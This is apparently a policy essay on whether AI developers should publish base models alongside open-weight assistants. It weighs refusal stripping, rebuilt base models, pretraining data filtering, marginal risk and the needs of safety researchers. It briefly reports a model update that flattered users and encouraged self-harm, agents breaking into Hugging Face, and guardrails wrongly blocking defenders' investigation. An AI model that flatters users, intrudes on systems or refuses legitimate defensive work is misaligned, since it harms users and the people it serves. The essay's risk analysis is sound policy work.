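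Refusals protect some people from some harm, which is a reason to publish an assistant with refusals. Those refusals work just as well if the base model is also released. A company that wants a well-behaved chatbot will still choose the assistant, because a base model makes a poor chatbot. The assistant's default refusals would be a reason to withhold the base model only if releasing it led people to use it instead of the assistant, and the people most likely to do that are those already looking for a model without refusals.

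### What the base model adds

Someone who removes the refusals from a finished model keeps the other abilities it gained in post-training, such as reasoning at length and using tools, which someone starting from the base model has to add. The Olmo 3 assistant was only slightly better than its base model at everyday procedures, but the difference is probably larger on long tasks that need tools. Wallace and colleagues started from a nearly finished gpt-oss when they played the attacker.

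A misuser who wants a base model may be able to make a rough one. VentureBeat reports that Jack Morris, a Cornell Tech doctoral student who also works at Meta, rebuilt a base-like version of gpt-oss-20b within two weeks of its release. Morris says he recovered the base model's "distribution with some error", meaning his model produces similar text, but he doesn't claim to have recovered the original weights. His model still behaved like a polite assistant in some circumstances.

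A rebuilt base model only approximates the original, which matters much more to researchers than to misusers. A misuser wants a model that answers, and an approximate one is enough. A researcher who wants to know what OpenAI's post-training changed has to compare the final weights with the actual weights from before post-training. If the rebuilt model shows a bias, the bias could have come from the original corpus, from post-training that the rebuild failed to reverse, or from the rebuild itself.

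There are still cases where a base model would give a misuser something extra:

- The developer may have suppressed dangerous knowledge after the base stage, for example with circuit breaking or another unlearning method. The base model then still has that knowledge in usable form, and people who can't retrain a model could get at it with a prompt.
- The base model may recite personal data or copyrighted text that the assistant has learned to withhold.
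- The base model may be easier to teach, as OLMo checkpoints from the middle of pretraining were in the study by Kim and colleagues. None of the studies described here has compared a base model with its finished assistant in this way, so this is only a possibility.

The first case would matter much more if developers had a safeguard they could add after pretraining that withstood long retraining. The base model would then be an easy way around the safeguard, so withholding the base model would be essential. So far, safeguards added after pretraining have failed early under retraining, including in the biology study by O'Brien and colleagues. When a release relies on filtering from the start of pretraining, the base model and the assistant lack the same knowledge.

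### Whether the remaining knowledge is dangerous

If a base model is hazardous because it learned something dangerous in pretraining, the finished model almost certainly has the same knowledge. gpt-oss scored higher on the long threat questions after OpenAI removed its refusals, which also suggests that finished models keep this knowledge, although extra training and a browser account for some of the increase.

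The danger in the base model is therefore mostly a reason to withhold both models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this position. It is a joint project of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. It recommends a full open release only if the risk is acceptable both for the model as published and for versions that others have stripped of refusals or retrained for harm. If a finished model passes this test, its risk is acceptable even without refusals, so its base model would probably pass too.

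Filtering removes more danger in some areas than in others. Casper and colleagues, reviewing work up to early 2026, think it can build durable safeguards when it covers an entire field of science or engineering, but does less for narrow scientific topics or for tendencies such as toxicity and willingness to comply. They leave the question open for offensive hacking, which overlaps heavily with defensive security.

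Thinking Machines likewise expects filtering to work best on knowledge that depends on specific findings, which includes much of biology, but calls this an open research question.

A cautious developer might withhold a filtered base model because it can't be sure the model is safe. The same uncertainty applies to the finished assistant, because refusals don't reduce the danger from anyone who can remove them. Withholding only the base model would make little sense unless the developer had some evidence that it was easier to retrain than the assistant.

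### Substitutes and marginal risk

To judge the marginal risk of a base model, a developer has to compare it with models that other developers have published and with the developer's own finished model.

Suppose a single number could describe what a misuser can achieve with a model. Let S be that number for the best model that others have already published, F for the developer's finished model with its refusals removed, and B for its base model. Publishing the base model alongside the finished one adds

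max(B, F, S) − max(F, S),

which is zero unless the base model beats both of the others. For Olmo 3 on everyday procedures, B is 38.3 and F is 43.2, so the base model adds nothing whatever the value of S. If the developer publishes only the base model, the release adds max(B, S) − S, which is positive whenever the base model is better than anything else available.

The formula leaves out effort. A base model saves a misuser the small effort of removing refusals, and it may be easier to adapt than the finished model if the finished model is released in compressed form, as gpt-oss is. The formula also treats ability as one quantity, although a base model can be better for some purposes, such as extracting memorised text.

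Base models below the frontier have many substitutes. Base versions of Qwen, Llama, Olmo 3, Kimi K2 and Trinity Large are all public, and assistants with their safeguards removed are also widely available. In late September 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards, according to a Tech Against Terrorism count reported by CBS News. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the best open models only several months behind the best closed ones. Withholding a base model of ordinary strength may therefore delay misusers by a few months at most.

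Open substitutes for frontier base models may be getting scarcer. Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (November 2026) that Alibaba had released its newest flagship Qwen model without weights and that Tencent had reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before publishing it. China's government had just proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. If developers keep withholding weights or reducing hacking ability before release, a strong unfiltered base model published next year could have no open equivalent.

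Withholding a new base model leaves older models available, and attackers already use them. The security company CrowdStrike found that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

thezvi's objection that small steps from one release to the next add up applies to comparisons with rivals' models. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers regularly review whether the accumulated steps have changed what they should publish. The objection doesn't apply to the comparison with the developer's own finished model, because releasing a base model weaker than its assistant doesn't change the baseline.

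### Three people who might download it

Withholding the base model would make almost no difference to a casual user with bad intentions, some patience and no training in machine learning. Tse and colleagues point out that such people don't have to modify a model themselves, because a more skilled group can remove the safeguards and publish the result. An assistant modified this way also suits them better than a base model, since it answers questions directly. Base models comply with malicious instructions too, as Wang and colleagues found, but they need more careful prompting.

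Filtering could make a difference, because removing a filtered model's refusals doesn't restore the facts left out of its training data. The protection would last until someone with the right data retrained the model and published the result. Thousands of people could then use that version, as with models whose refusals have been removed.

It is unclear how many people like this exist. Apart from the one extremist chatbot, Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models it tested. Its benchmark checks whether a model provides what someone asked for but doesn't test whether the person could act on it, so it measures how readily the model complies and only part of its ability to help.

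A skilled group with computing power can remove refusals itself and would normally start from the finished model to keep its reasoning ability. If the model's training data lacked hazardous biology, the group's main problem would be finding good text to retrain it on, and withholding the base model wouldn't make that harder. The group might still prefer the base model if it had its own post-training methods and wanted to avoid the assistant's habits. Having the base model would probably save it some time and computing, but would rarely decide whether the project succeeded. For the largest models, Tse and colleagues expect the risk to be concentrated in groups like this, because few others can run or retrain them.

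Withholding the base model hurts safety researchers more than it hurts either kind of misuser. Someone studying how refusals form needs the model from before refusal training, and a rebuilt approximation could mislead them. A university may also forbid its staff from making or keeping a model stripped of its safeguards, while a misuser has no such rules to follow.

### What researchers lose

Tests of memorisation work poorly on a model that has been trained as an assistant. If it has learned not to recite text, it may stop or change the subject when a researcher gives it the opening of a passage. The researcher then can't tell whether the model has forgotten the rest or has only learned not to output it.

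Studies of bias have a similar problem. If an assistant describes two groups of people differently, the cause could be the web text it learned from or the example answers its developer chose for post-training. Comparing the base model with the assistant would help separate these causes, which matters because the developer would have to change the corpus to fix the first and the post-training examples to fix the second.

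Research on post-training depends on having both a base model and its post-trained version. Laubrock's comparison of six such pairs relied on published base models, as did the finding that base models already separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Thinking Machines claims more broadly that people understand how shallow refusals are only because researchers could study open weights directly. Most of that work needed only a finished model, so it supports releasing weights in general more than releasing base models in particular.

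Withholding the base model also deprives outsiders of a direct way to test the developer's claims about filtering. If a company says it removed dangerous virology from its training data, a tester with the base model could ask it multiple-choice and fill-in questions about virology and neighbouring subjects, and look for lower scores on virology. If the finished model refuses the questions, it scores zero whether or not it knows the answers, as gpt-oss did on the long threat questions. The tester could train the model further to remove the refusals, but that might change what the model knows or how well its answers reflect that knowledge.

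A high score from the finished model also wouldn't prove that the filter had failed, because post-training could have taught the model some of the missing facts.

This loss is real but limited. Wallace and colleagues saw substantial refusals on only one of their four main biology tests. The other three are harmless stand-ins that drew few refusals, so outsiders can run tests like them on the finished model. A base model is awkward to test and can get questions wrong even when it has learned the answers. Measuring how much the filter removed also requires a second model trained on the unfiltered data, as in the biology study. The base model would still help, because developers publish so little else. Casper and colleagues note that model cards often leave out how much data the developer filtered and how much computing it used to do so, which makes it hard to tell why one filter worked and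 another didn't.

In July 2026, companies including Microsoft, NVIDIA and Amazon signed an open letter in favour of open weights. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories, including OpenAI, which joined later. They warn that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". The letter isn't about base models, but an open model has a milder version of the same problem if outsiders can't test its filter directly.

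Refusals can also obstruct defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed models. CBS News reports that the models' guardrails misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open models instead. A base model might help in cases like this, though a security team under pressure would probably prefer an assistant with fewer refusals.

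A developer could keep most of these benefits without releasing the base model to everyone. Tse and colleagues, Casper and colleagues and Thinking Machines all recommend releasing models in stages, for example to vetted researchers first or through a monitored service. A university group could then run its memorisation and filtering tests on the real base model. But the developer would still choose who gets access and on what terms, which weakens outside checks on its claims, and smaller groups might be left out.

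### Weights that nobody can recall

People who favour withholding often point out that a release is permanent. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, chief executive Dario Amodei writes that open models may be riskier than closed ones because guardrails and monitoring are very hard to apply to them, and "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". He opposes a ban on open models and calls those without dangerous abilities a public good, but he wants developers to test every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release.

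Amodei also disputes the open letter's argument that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a defence would take years. If he is right, one mistaken release could do enormous harm, and a developer should be willing to give up some research benefits to avoid a small chance of that harm. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Amodei acknowledges that some people accuse it of trying to protect its business.

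Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference between hosted and downloadable models with two examples from OpenAI. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

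The second part of the argument is that a developer can test a model only with the retraining techniques that exist when it is released, but misusers can apply better ones to the same weights for years afterwards. Casper and colleagues note that a little further training, or letting a model reason for longer, can make it much more capable than advertised, and that researchers poorly understand this untapped ability in open models. For example, Moonshot's further post-training greatly improved Kimi K3's hacking ability. Moonshot had far more computing power than most misusers, but techniques tend to need less of it over time.

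This worry applies especially to base models, which new post-training methods can improve the most because they have had no post-training. Reinforcement learning alone taught MAI-Thinking-1 to reason, so someone could give a base model published years ago a skill that its developer had no way to test for.

But the finished model has the same weakness. Once a developer publishes an assistant, misusers have permanent access to its weights and can retrain them with any future method. Morris's rebuild suggests that they could undo some of the post-training first. Withholding the base model therefore reduces the long-term risk only to the extent that the base model is easier to retrain for misuse than the assistant. Nobody seems to have measured that difference, but a developer could run the same retraining attack on both models before release.

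Because an open release is permanent, there is a better case for delaying the base model's release than for withholding it forever. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can open a closed model later but can't undo an open release. The developer could publish the assistant first, give vetted researchers the base model, and release the base model to everyone once retraining tests have found nothing alarming. Z.AI followed a similar order with GLM-5.3, giving access first to vetted security partners and then through its hosted service, and publishing the weights only after safety evaluations. Researchers without early access would have to wait, but by the time the base model was public, other open models would often have caught up with it, so its release would add less risk.
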